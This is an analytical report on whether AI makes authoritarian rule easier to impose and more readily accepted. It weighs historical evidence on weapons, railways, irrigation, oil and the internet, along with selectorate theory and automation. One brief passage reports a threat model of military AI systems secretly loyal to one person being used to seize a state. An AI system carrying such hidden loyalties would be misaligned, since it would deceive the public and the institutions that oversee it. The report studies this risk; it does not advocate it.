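# Powerful technology, insecurity and the acceptance of authoritarian rule

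## The two claims and the terms they rest on

Under authoritarian rule, people cannot remove their leaders in a free election, and courts, parliament and the press do little to restrain those leaders. Recent warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often combine two explanations of how such rule comes about and lasts. The first is about the tools that rulers have, and the second is about the condition of the people they rule. The explanations have separate histories and evidence, and a person can believe either without the other.

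The claim about tools is that powerful technology makes it easier for a few people to control many. A ruler who wants to stay in office has to find out who opposes him, persuade those he can, and use force on the rest. He needs other people to do this work, and they can refuse. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI, makes a strong form of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the humans who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that AI would remove this limit. He most fears its use for surveillance, propaganda, fully autonomous weapons, and strategic advice on how to get the most out of the other three.

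The claim about the ruled is that people whose basic needs are insecure are more willing to accept a dictator. The American president Franklin Roosevelt (1938), in *Excerpts from a Fireside Chat on Economic Conditions*, told radio listeners that democracy had disappeared in several great nations whose people did not dislike it. He said they had grown tired of unemployment and of seeing their children hungry, and in desperation gave up liberty in the hope of getting something to eat. Six years later, in the *State of the Union Message to Congress*, Roosevelt (1944) called people who are hungry and out of a job "the stuff of which dictatorships are made". Both speeches argued for a programme (in 1938 he wanted Congress to fund relief and public works during a recession), so they state the claim but offer little evidence for it.

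### The joint argument

Put together, the two claims give an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. The cost of watching, persuading and coercing people limits what rulers can do.
2. Some technologies lower those costs.
3. AI lowers them a great deal.
4. Insecurity raises acceptance of authoritarian rule.
5. AI may raise insecurity.
6. So AI makes authoritarian rule easier to impose, and makes people readier to accept it.

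The idea that cost limits rulers would be doubtful if, among dictators facing equally restive populations, those who spent little on police, informers and propaganda lasted as long as those who spent heavily. Rulers would then be surviving because of something else, such as economic growth or a divided opposition.

Inventions that helped the ruled at least as much as their rulers are possible counterexamples to the premise about technology in general. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the printing press, which helped shift power from the church towards city merchants. One such case doesn't weaken a premise about "some" technologies, but many would if the inventions that looked most useful for control had generally left rulers no safer than before.

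Premise (3) is harder to establish than it looks because it is about a net effect. It fails if AI helps people expose abuse, organise and hide as much as it helps rulers control them, or if the systems make so many mistakes that a police force needs as many officers as before. 80,000 Hours describes several routes to a more even outcome: competition could keep putting smarter models in consumers' hands, companies that have fallen behind could catch up, and AI could make government more transparent. Amodei replies that defences against powerful AI will need comparably powerful AI, and that ordinary populations won't have it. Evidence can settle whether he is right about access. His reply is much weaker if citizens, journalists and opposition parties can use systems about as good as those the security services run.

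Survey or experimental evidence that insecure people value free elections as much as everyone else does could undermine the premise that insecurity raises acceptance of authoritarian rule. So could historical evidence that hardship topples dictators as readily as democracies, since this would suggest that insecurity turns people against whoever is in office. Roosevelt's version of the premise is conditional, because he blamed weak government as well as hunger and held that a democracy able to protect people "from fear and starvation" succeeds. If researchers found that hardship does not increase support for dictators where an elected government delivers relief, the result would be consistent with his version but would count against the premise without his condition.

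Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In his later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he is more guarded about what happens after that. He describes a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, and proposes wage insurance and, if the demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. The premise would be weaker if displaced workers soon found comparable work, or if income support arrived on time and people trusted it to last. AI might even reduce some insecurity, since faster growth and better medicine could leave more people sure of food and care. The word "may" makes premise (5) very easy to satisfy, so the more useful questions are how much insecurity there would be, and whose.

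Premises (1) to (3) support the conclusion's claim that authoritarian rule becomes "easier to impose", and premises (4) and (5) support its claim that people become "readier to accept" it. A country that used AI heavily, lost many jobs to it and showed no drift towards authoritarian rule would be evidence against both claims. If the first claim is true, the second matters somewhat less, because a ruler who needs less cooperation from other people has less need of their acceptance. A ruler with the obedient drone army of Amodei's worst case would hardly need to be popular. Acceptance matters most before that point, while would-be dictators still have to win elections, recruit police and keep an economy running. Job loss is relevant to both claims. It may frighten people, and it may also take away the leverage they have from being needed to run the economy.

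### Authoritarian rule, totalitarian rule and power concentration

"Dictatorship" is a synonym for authoritarian rule, and the dictator can be one man, a party or a committee of officers. An authoritarian country can also hold elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, sorts what it calls autocracies into two groups. A closed autocracy has no multiparty election for the head of the executive. An electoral autocracy has one, but freedom of expression and association is too limited, or the contest too unfair, for voters to have a real choice. China is a closed autocracy and Russia an electoral one. V-Dem therefore distinguishes autocracy from democracy by elections and the freedoms around them. Strong courts and a strong parliament distinguish a liberal democracy from an electoral one.

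Totalitarian rule is authoritarian rule that also tries to direct private life, belief and association. An authoritarian ruler may be satisfied if the people who despise him keep quiet, but a totalitarian ruler wants to know about their contempt and change it. Amodei describes a totalitarian tool when he imagines AI drawing up a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

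At the end of 2025 Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, though because of borderline cases the number of autocracies could be between 84 and 105. About six billion people, 74% of the world's population, lived in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Electoral autocracies held 46% of the world's population and closed ones 28%. India has a large effect on this trend, because the research site Our World in Data includes its 1.4 billion people, about a sixth of humanity, among those who have lost democratic rights. The American organisation Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties, and its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports a twentieth consecutive year of decline. *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026), a HeraldNet article by the same authors, says that the share of people living in countries rated "free" fell from 46% in 2005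 to 21%. The other 79% do not all live under dictatorship, since some are in countries rated "partly free".

Power concentration is a related but separate idea. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* starts from the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". On this account, a person holds some power whenever their refusal can stop something. Power concentrates when fewer people have to agree before a decision binds everyone. For example, power is more concentrated in a country where the president can close a newspaper by telephoning the chief of police than in one where a minister needs a law from parliament, an order from a judge and police officers willing to enforce it.

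A country can move some way toward authoritarian rule and still be a democracy. Nord and colleagues describe a rapid concentration of power in the American presidency during 2025, when their measure of how far the legislature constrains the executive fell by a third. The electoral side of American democracy held steady that year, and they still class the United States as an electoral democracy. Writers on AI usually mean something much more drastic. Stead and Hobbs count a case as extreme only if AI helps one actor or a small group acquire power, they use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

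Their definition distinguishes gaining power from keeping it, and a tool that helps with one may do little for the other. 80,000 Hours discusses the danger of military AI systems secretly loyal to one person, which would help that person seize a state. Mass surveillance is most useful to someone who already commands the police. Some of the mechanisms that Stead and Hobbs list concern only keeping power. Leadership has often changed because leaders died or societies changed their minds, but values built into AI systems could persist through either.

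Even without AI, authoritarian rule tends to persist. Freedom House reports that 71% of the countries it rated "not free" in 2005 have remained so. More than 85% of "free" countries also kept their rating, but fewer than half of "partly free" countries did, so most of the changes were in that group. These ratings apply to countries, not rulers, and authoritarian rule can continue after a dictator loses power. Syria and Gabon have both emerged from decades of dynastic rule, but Freedom House still rates both "not free".

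### Preference, toleration and compliance

The term "acceptance" covers three attitudes that can produce the same behaviour. For example, when a president postpones an election for the second time and the opposition calls a march in the capital, three neighbours there may all stay at home, each with a different attitude.

The retired officer stays in because he wants the president to remain. He thinks elections only bring in crooks, and he would happily vote to abolish them. This is preference, which means wanting authoritarian rule or knowingly voting for it. The baker would rather have the election, but flour is cheap and the streets are quiet, and on balance she can live with things as they are. This is toleration, which means putting up with authoritarian rule for the sake of other benefits. The nurse would march if she dared, but she works in a state hospital, there are cameras over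 the square, and a colleague who marched last year no longer has a job. This is compliance, which means obeying from fear or dependence, regardless of what one wants.

Counting the people in the square would not show why each neighbour stayed at home. Opinion polls in a dictatorship have a similar weakness, because frightened people have good reason to give the same answers as loyal ones. The neighbours' reasons become visible only when something changes. If the cameras fail, the nurse goes out, and if the price of bread doubles, the baker may go with her, but the officer stays at home in either case. The difference matters for AI as well, because surveillance works on people like the nurse, whereas propaganda is meant to make people like the baker as loyal as the officer.

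Toleration of authoritarian rule is harder to distinguish from a preference for it when people vote. Roosevelt said that hungry citizens did not dislike democracy, which sounds like toleration, but he also said that they chose to sacrifice their liberty. Someone who knowingly votes for a dictator has expressed a preference, even if they did so out of hunger.

### Basic-needs, economic and psychological insecurity

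"Insecurity" covers people in very different positions. Some face basic-needs insecurity, which means they cannot be sure of food, water, shelter, health care or physical safety. A farmer whose rains have failed, for example, does not know whether his family will eat in the spring. Poverty severe enough to make this kind of insecurity likely is still common. 80,000 Hours reports that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day.

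Economic insecurity is the risk or fear of losing income or work, whether or not the person can still meet basic needs. An accounts clerk on a decent salary is economically insecure if she hears that her firm is trying out software that does most of her job and fears dismissal, even if she never struggles to buy food. Psychological insecurity is a felt loss of safety, control, status or certainty. A retired dentist with a paid-off house and a safe pension may feel it when he follows the news about crime, no longer recognises the town he grew up in, and senses that society is breaking down with nobody in charge.

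One person can have all of these at once, and in a country without unemployment benefits the clerk may be only a few months away from the farmer's position. Roosevelt had little reason to separate them, since a government programme can reasonably address them all. His 1944 list of economic rights included food, homes and medical care alongside protection from the "economic fears" of old age, sickness, accident and unemployment. A hypothesis about why people accept dictators has to be narrower. Amodei's forecast about white-collar jobs concerns the clerk, and proof that hunger drives farmers towards strongmen would be weak evidence about her.

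Premise (4) covers nine possible links, since there are three kinds of insecurity and three forms of acceptance, and evidence for one link is at best weak evidence for the others. If the farmer attends the governor's rally because the governor's truck brings the water, he is complying, and he may detest the governor. The dentist has never gone hungry, but he wants a strong leader to restore order, which is a real preference for authoritarian rule.

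## Older technologies and the power of rulers

The history of weapons, transport and farming can help test the premise that some technologies make it easier for rulers to control people. In October 1945, about ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that hardly anyone was asking how difficult the new weapon was to make. He thought the answer mattered greatly because despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, while ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

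### Orwell's rule and four weapons

A testable version of Orwell's claim is that as the decisive weapon becomes more expensive and harder to make, popular uprisings fail more often and fewer countries become democratic. He expected exceptions, so a single dictatorship with muskets would not refute him. He also held that a simple weapon helps the weak only while nobody can counter it effectively.

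The musket is Orwell's best example. Craftsmen could make one almost anywhere, and he credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. But kings had muskets too. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, count 362,000 soldiers under Louis XIV of France, an absolute monarch, during the Nine Years' War of the 1690s. Hariri and Wingender, in *The Perils of Modern Arms*, a summary of their research at the University of Copenhagen, explain that muskets took little training and worked best when many men fired at once. To win, a ruler needed a large army and officials to collect taxes, conscript men and supply them. An army of musketeers was therefore expensive even though each musket was cheap, and the number of people needed to carry the weapon seems to have mattered at least as much as its price.

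The evidence on tanks and other modern arms comes closer to what Orwell expected. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, recorded when each country adopted 29 kinds of weapon, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. They divided autocracies into a better-armed and a worse-armed half, after allowing for income per head, and compared what happened when a resistance movement started. Resistance raised the chance of democratisation a year later by 15 percentage points in the worse-armed half, while the effect in the better-armed half was too small to distinguish from zero. Since 1816, worse-armed autocracies have become democracies about twice as often as better-armed ones, although most of that gap comes from before the Second World War and after 1989. Arms made less difference during the Cold War, perhaps because the superpowers supported friendly dictators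 whether they were well armed or not.

These are correlations, and dictators who are secure for other reasons may also be able to afford more tanks. Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, tried to address this problem by predicting each country's arsenal from the weapons that other countries had adopted, giving nearby countries the most weight. The method works only if foreign arsenals affect a country's chance of democracy solely through its own arsenal. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis and found that the main results held when they gave old weapons less weight and when they left out each country, decade and region in turn. They were less sure about the assumption because, in a limited test, the predictor was related to income, trade and war, any of which might affect democracy other than through a country's arsenal.

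Even if the effect is causal, the mechanism differs somewhat from the one Orwell described. A tank costs far more than a musket, but Hariri and Wingender point out that modern arms also destroy more per dollar and per soldier. Wingender told the magazine Scientia that today's autocrats therefore need less money and fewer loyal men. Tanks are too expensive for rebels, but they make repression cheaper for a ruler who can buy them. Advanced arms protect a dictator against every kind of regime change that Hariri and Wingender examined except military coups. An autonomous army would protect him against those too, because it would have no soldiers to rebel.

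The atomic bomb was as expensive as Orwell feared, and by his rule that expensive weapons favor despotism, it should have produced the worst despotism of all. He foresaw two or three super-states that never used the bomb on each other but threatened people who could not retaliate, leaving the oppressed no power to revolt. He was roughly right about the super-states but wrong about the revolts. France tested a bomb in 1960 and gave up Algeria in 1962, and the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991 despite having thousands of warheads. A weapon that destroys a city is little use to a ruler who wants to put down a revolt there and keep the city, so Orwell's rule only makes sense for weapons that can decide a fight inside a country.

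A small drone is cheap, easy to smuggle and simple to fly, so Orwell would presumably have called it democratic. Weapons that used to belong only to strong states have reached weaker groups. Burilkov's *The democratisation of asymmetry* describes how precision-guided missiles and similar capabilities spread to militias such as the Houthis in Yemen, whose attacks led Qatar to suspend gas deliveries to Europe even though Western warships were in the Red Sea. But the Houthis govern much of northern Yemen and don't hold free elections. Cheap weapons can divide power among more armed groups without making the people who live under them any freer. Police forces can buy small drones too. Orwell thought a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no "answer" to it, and jamming may prove to be one.

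### Mass armies and political rights

Ordinary people may have gained less from owning guns than from rulers needing them as soldiers. According to this argument, the difficulty of supplying food limited the size of armies before railways. Soldiers could walk to a war, but somebody had to haul their supplies, and an army that lived off the land starved if it stayed in one place. Railways removed that limit, so a state could put a tenth of its population in the army. It could not afford to pay so many people what they would earn elsewhere, so it conscripted them, and people accept conscription more readily when nobody can buy an exemption. Rulers who asked this much of everyone had to offer something in return, such as the vote.

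Onorato and colleagues tested the claim about railways on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using 443 country-years of war. Armies were about two million men larger after 1859, when France first made serious use of railways in a campaign. The share of the population in uniform rose by two percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. Most of the 1859 jump disappears once the calculation includes track length, as one would expect if railways caused it. They found no similar jump after 1789, although scholars often credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. France had 800,000 soldiers under Napoleon in 1812 and more than five million in the First World War.

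Governments that expected a war might have built more railways, which would produce the same pattern. Onorato and colleagues present evidence that such governments tended to nationalise their railways but not to lay more track. After 1970, about when cruise missiles became practical, wartime armies shrank again by more than a million men on average. This finding is weaker because the link with cruise missiles disappears when the two world wars are excluded from the data.

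The evidence that rulers granted rights in exchange for soldiers is much weaker. Onorato and colleagues measured the size of armies, not the concessions governments made to fill them. They found that the share of people in the military was a little over one percentage point higher in democracies, but this may only mean that people with rights are more willing to serve. Examples from individual countries are mixed. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to almost all men and many women in 1918. Russia made conscription universal in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906, and Stalin later fielded one of the largest armies in history without holding a free election. Onorato and colleagues also mention the Chinese communists, whose soldiers fought in the 1940s after a land reform had abolished the landlords' privileges. The reform made people more equal but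 did not give them a free vote. A ruler's need for soldiers gives people bargaining power, but he may be able to offer them land or status instead of elections, and terror can make bargaining impossible.

Hariri and Wingender think modern weapons have taken away much of this bargaining power. In *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, published in the Journal of Politics, they report that since at least 1850 countries outside Western Europe have adopted new weapons much faster than other new technology. Their rulers could therefore entrench themselves while popular demand for political reform was still weak. Countries with this imbalance have less democracy, more repression and more corrupt bureaucracies. But it is hard to tell how much of that comes from conscripts losing leverage, because the weapons that let a ruler manage with fewer soldiers also make those soldiers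 better at putting down a revolt.

### Water and grain

Irrigation canals may be among the oldest technologies that strengthened rulers. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the German-American historian Karl Wittfogel argued that large waterworks led to despotism in places such as ancient Egypt and China, because someone had to command the workers who dug and maintained them.

In *Irrigation and Autocracy*, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) tested the connection on modern countries. They used geography and climate to identify places where farming depends on irrigation, rather than measuring how much irrigation each country had, because powerful rulers may build more canals. These countries score about six points lower on a 21-point democracy scale than countries where rain waters the crops. Wingender told ScienceNordic that North African countries are markedly less democratic than European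 ones largely because of the kind of farming they had. This is a strong claim, since the two regions also differ in oil wealth and colonial history. But the team found a similar pattern among regions within countries, which makes a purely national explanation less likely.

Wittfogel stressed the officials who ran the waterworks. *Irrigation and Autocracy* instead attributes the effect to landowners in dry areas, who could monopolise both the water and the land worth farming, which made them strong enough to resist democracy. Landholding is more unequal where dependence on irrigation is greater, both in modern countries and in premodern societies that ethnographers surveyed. On this account, irrigation gives power to whoever controls the water, which may be a group of landowning families rather than a single ruler.

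Research on crops concerns an earlier stage, when states first formed. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that the rise of states depended on whether a tax collector could carry the crop away. The usual explanation is that farming produced a surplus, which then fed kings, officials and soldiers. Wheat is easy to tax because farmers harvest it within a short season and store it for the year, so the collector knows when to come and where to look. Cassava is a root that farmers can dig up at any time and that rots soon afterwards, so a distant king can't live on it, however much a village grows.

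Mayshar and colleagues used records of 1,248 preindustrial societies, ranked on five levels from no authority above the local community to a large state. Since rulers might make people grow grain, the researchers predicted each society's main crop from how many more calories its land could yield from cereals than from roots and tubers. They estimated that relying on cereals raises a society by more than one level, for instance from a large chiefdom to a state. Fertile land made no difference once they accounted for the choice of crop. They found the same pattern in the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after Columbus. Hierarchy grew where the new plants increased the advantage of cereals over roots, but not where they only made the land more productive.

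The study's direct evidence on taxation covers only 56 societies, and the researchers accept that grain might have worked in other ways, such as by encouraging trade or requiring someone to manage a shared granary. A state also need not be a dictatorship, since democracies collect taxes too. In the study's formal model, farmers are better off under a self-serving elite than under none, because the elite keeps bandits away. The study is therefore good evidence that wealth which is easy to find and carry makes people easier to govern, but much weaker evidence about how harshly they will be governed.

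### Whether a tool can favour dictators

Calling a weapon "tyrannical" implies that a thing can have political leanings, and historians and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that makes sense. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), the American historian Lewis Mumford argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Democratic technics are small in scale and controlled by the farmer or craftsman who uses them. Authoritarian technics are large, centrally controlled systems, which Mumford traced to the early kings who organised huge workforces to build pyramids. He thought these systems had a serious weakness because they relied on human workers, who could disobey, and that automation was removing this weakness. He also thought modern people went along with centralised systems in return for the goods they supplied, a bargain he called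 a "magnificent bribe". This is close to what toleration means in this report.

Mumford's two categories are so broad that it is hard to place a bicycle factory in either. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner made the narrower claim that people sometimes build a political purpose into a design. His famous example was the bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built low to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because the rules already barred buses from those roads.

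Winner also thought that some tools need a certain kind of authority no matter who designs them. His clearest case was the atomic bomb, which a strict chain of command has to control. But he thought a democracy could try to keep that kind of authority from spreading to the rest of society, so he didn't conclude that a country with the bomb must become a dictatorship.

Many people object that institutions decide how a technology is used. Britain and tsarist Russia both had railways and, eventually, universal conscription, but only Britain became a democracy. France, a democracy, and the Soviet Union, a dictatorship, both had nuclear weapons. A court can stop the police from using equipment they already own, provided that the police obey the court.

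This is a good objection to the idea that a tool determines a political system, but tools still affect what rulers can do and how difficult it is. Before railways, neither autocratic nor parliamentary governments could have kept millions of men in the field, so neither had to decide what to offer them. A king will struggle to collect taxes from subjects who live on cassava. Technology can also change political institutions. If Bentzen and colleagues are right, irrigation did this by creating a class of landowners with good reason to oppose elections.

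A new tool can make it easier for rulers to control people or for people to resist them. Orwell concentrated on the price of weapons, but an expensive weapon such as the tank can make each person cheaper to control. The number of operators a tool needs also matters, because each of them can refuse orders or change sides. Concealment helps whoever has something to hide. Rebels could smuggle rifles, and root crops in the ground are harder to tax than grain in a granary. Copying can help either side, although few rebels have ever managed to copy an air force. By 1870, only a few years after Prussia had shown in two wars what breech-loading rifles could do, nearly every state had them, and according to Orwell so did many peoples fighting for independence.

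### The internet as a supposed liberator

By these standards the early internet seemed to favor the ruled. One person could publish on it for almost nothing, often anonymously, and readers could copy a banned text faster than officials could find it. In 1989 Ronald Reagan predicted that the "David of the microchip" would bring down the Goliath of totalitarianism. In 2000 Bill Clinton said that China's attempts to control the internet were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. Radio had raised similar hopes. George Orwell wrote in 1945 that people had once expected it to bring nations together, but it had become a means of cutting them off from one another.

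The optimists were partly right. Protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used social media to organise in 2011, and both countries' presidents fell within weeks. Egypt's government shut off almost all internet access during the protests and lost power anyway. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined surveys from 116 countries with maps of mobile coverage and found that approval of governments fell as mobile internet arrived, but only where the authorities did not censor it.

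In *The Net Delusion* (2011), Evgeny Morozov argued that dictators could use the internet for surveillance and propaganda, and that online entertainment might keep many people away from politics. China blocked foreign sites and made its own companies police their users. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts before the censors could delete them and checked which ones disappeared. The censors left up a lot of harsh criticism but removed posts that might bring crowds onto the streets, including some that supported the government. A ruler who censors this way can learn what people are angry about and still make it hard for them to act together.

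Nord and colleagues found that the share of people living in autocracies had grown since 2005, the same period in which most of humanity was going online. This doesn't show that the internet caused the change, but it is not what Reagan and Clinton led people to expect. The internet remained cheap and easy to copy, but concealment became harder because people moved onto a few large platforms and onto phones that companies could often link to their users' real names. A government could then ask a company for information that informers once had to gather. Censorship still took a great deal of labour. King and colleagues reported that Chinese websites employed up to 1,000 censors each.

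## Why rulers depend on other people, and what AI changes

Besides censors, an authoritarian ruler needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out his orders, and workers who produce something he can tax. If enough of them refuse, he loses power. In March 1920 a brigade of mutinous troops took Berlin, Germany's elected government fled, and a nationalist politician named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Senior civil servants would not work for him, the central bank would not release any money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off the capital's electricity. Kapp gave up after four days.

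Refusal doesn't always help democracy, though. Kapp got into Berlin because most of the army's commanders had declined to fire on fellow soldiers to protect the government. A single refusal may also achieve nothing. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best army units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers took the troops in, and a military court later sent Xu to prison. A ruler's safety depends on how many people must cooperate with him and how easily he can replace those who won't.

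### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory is an attempt to predict how rulers behave from the number of people they depend on. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues distinguish the selectorate, which is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, which is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee. In a large democracy, nearly every adult belongs to the selectorate, and a winning coalition takes millions of voters. Leaders keep the coalition happy with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water or honest courts, and with private rewards that they can restrict to supporters, such as import licences.

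Suppose a ruler has revenue of 1,000. If he spends it all on a public good, everyone in the country gets a benefit worth 5 units. If he spends it on private rewards, he divides it equally among the members of his winning coalition, who care only about what they receive themselves. A coalition of 500 prefers the public good, because private rewards would give each member only 2 units. If the coalition shrinks below 200, private rewards become worth more than 5 units to each member, and at 50 they are worth 20. The ruler will then abandon the public good even though his revenue hasn't changed, and everyone outside the coalition will go from 5 units to nothing.

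For any revenue R and a public good that gives each person g, a coalition of W people does better from private rewards when W is less than R/g. Economic growth alone would therefore not protect people from a shrinking coalition. If AI multiplied revenue by ten and the ruler could buy ten times as much of the public good, the threshold would still be 200. But if AI made the public good itself ten times cheaper, so that 1,000 bought everyone 50 units, the threshold would fall to 20, and even a coalition of 50 would prefer the public good to private rewards. Very cheap AI doctors and tutors might have this effect. People could then enjoy good services under a ruler who hardly needed them, but they could not stop him if he decided to withdraw those services.

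The size of the selectorate affects how loyal the coalition is. Suppose one of the 50 considers backing a challenger, who will also need only 50 supporters and can pick new ones after winning. If there are 100 people to pick from, the defector has an even chance of a place worth 20 units, so defecting is worth 10 on average. If there are 5,000, his chance is one in a hundred and defecting is worth 0.2. The challenger could promise public goods instead, but once in office he too would do better with private rewards. A ruler whose supporters are this easy to replace can give them much less than 20 and keep the rest. In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore advise the aspiring dictator, tongue in cheek, to keep his coalition small and the pool of possible replacements large.

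AI could shrink the coalition a ruler depends on by doing the work of officers and officials whose support the ruler now has to buy. It could also make them more obedient before it replaced any of them, because people who know that software could do their jobs have less bargaining power.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) criticised the statistical method behind some of the main results in *The Logic of Political Survival*, the book that sets out the theory at length. Bueno de Mesquita's team accepted much of the criticism but still held that leaders with larger coalitions provide more public goods. The coalition's membership seems to matter as well as its size. South Korea's generals in the 1970s and China's party leaders since 1978 answered to few people, yet they built schools and ports and presided over very fast growth. The simple version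 of the theory also leaves out people who have no say in choosing the leader but can still riot, or cut off the leader's revenue by stopping work.

### Oil states and the resource curse

In the worked example, the ruler receives revenue of 1,000 without having to raise it. Most rulers have to collect revenue from people who work, and those people can hide income, emigrate or strike. Oil states are closest to the example, because a fairly small workforce, often largely foreign, can produce most of the government's income. If rulers treat people well because they need their labour and taxes, oil states should be less democratic than other countries.

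In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the more a country relied on exports of oil or minerals, the less democratic it tended to be, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. Scholars call this pattern the political resource curse. Ross found some support for the explanation that governments with oil money tax lightly and spend generously, which reduces the pressure on them to be accountable. They can also afford larger security forces.

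Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They suspected that oil states were authoritarian for older reasons, since the Gulf monarchies were already authoritarian before anyone drilled there. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that on the whole countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the money matters a great deal, and the same may be true of AI. A government that taxed or owned a hugely profitable AI industry would be more like Saudi Arabia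 after it nationalised its oil than would a government whose AI companies kept most of their profits.

The curse may also arise because owners cannot move an oil field abroad. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, points out that democracy is less frightening to the rich when they can move their wealth to another country if voters tax it too heavily. AI wealth is only partly mobile, since a company can copy a trained model to another country in hours but cannot do the same with a data centre and the power station next to it.

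Norway found its large offshore oil field in 1969 and stayed democratic, which is some evidence that oil money does more to keep dictators in office than to bring down established democracies. Venezuela, also an oil producer, gives a reason to doubt that established democracies are safe, because it held competitive elections for four decades before sliding into authoritarian rule.

### Workers who are no longer needed

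Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) extend the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies have invested in people's health, schooling and safety largely because people produced the wealth. If AI produced it instead, the powerful would earn more by investing in AI than in people, and would have less reason to look after everyone else. 80,000 Hours similarly writes that governments benefit when people are healthy and contented, because they work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose at least the first two of these reasons to care about its citizens.

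Some history supports this. Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon Democracy* (2011) traces part of the rise of mass democracy to coal. A modern economy could not run without coal, which reached the cities through a few mines, railways and docks where a modest number of workers could stop the supply. Oil needed fewer workers, and pipelines and tankers made it easier to route around a strike. Conscripts had similar leverage when rulers needed mass armies. Von Knebel adds that industrialists in Britain and the United States came to depend on educated workers, which made universal schooling attractive to people in power. But he also notes a weakness in this explanation. The benefits of schooling took decades to arrive and were spread across the whole economy, so any one factory owner had little to gain from supporting it.

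Pensioners are a difficulty for Drago and Laine's argument. Most retired people in rich democracies produce little that the state can tax, and many cost it a great deal in pensions and medical care. Governments still court them because they vote, so economic usefulness is evidently not the only thing that gets a government's attention, at least where elections are free. A defender of the intelligence curse could answer that pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old, and that no democracy has ever had a majority whose labour it could do without. That is true, so the example doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that people can keep political influence for years after losing economic leverage.

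Partial automation may even increase some workers' power. If AI ran most of an economy but still needed human electricians, those electricians would have the kind of power Mitchell's coal miners had. The full curse requires AI and robots to replace nearly all labour, including the work of maintaining them. Drago and Laine don't think this outcome is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes ordinary workers more productive and to spread it widely. They also want countries to strengthen their democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power.

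*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without human participation. A company may replace its analysts with AI because its competitors have done so. A ministry may let AI draft its rules because the drafts are better and arrive in minutes. Each decision is sensible and nobody intends to disempower anyone, but people end up with less influence over society as a whole. Losing influence in one area can also weaken it in another, for example when companies that employ few people use their profits to lobby for laws that favour such companies.

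AI systems that faithfully served their users would offer only limited protection against this danger. They could warn users and help them avoid it, but a faithful adviser to a single company might well tell it to automate, since holding back alone would ruin the company and save nobody. Companies would then need to coordinate, and societies have sometimes solved such problems. Factory owners who employed children because their competitors did eventually faced laws that bound them all. It is uncertain whether a parliament could act fast enough this time. 80,000 Hours worries that events could move so quickly that elections would be too far apart for voters to have much influence.

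AI might also help citizens act together. It could summarise what millions of people want, which would make direct democracy more practical, and it could do a campaign's legal research and translation for almost nothing. In 2015 Taiwan's government used Polis, a program that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, to find where opposing camps agreed on regulating Uber. But Taiwan's government wanted to know what its citizens thought, and it could lose an election. Organisation gives people power over an unwilling ruler mainly because together they can withhold something he needs, so even a perfectly organised general strike would not have troubled Kapp if machines had been running the trains.

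### Automated armies and ministries

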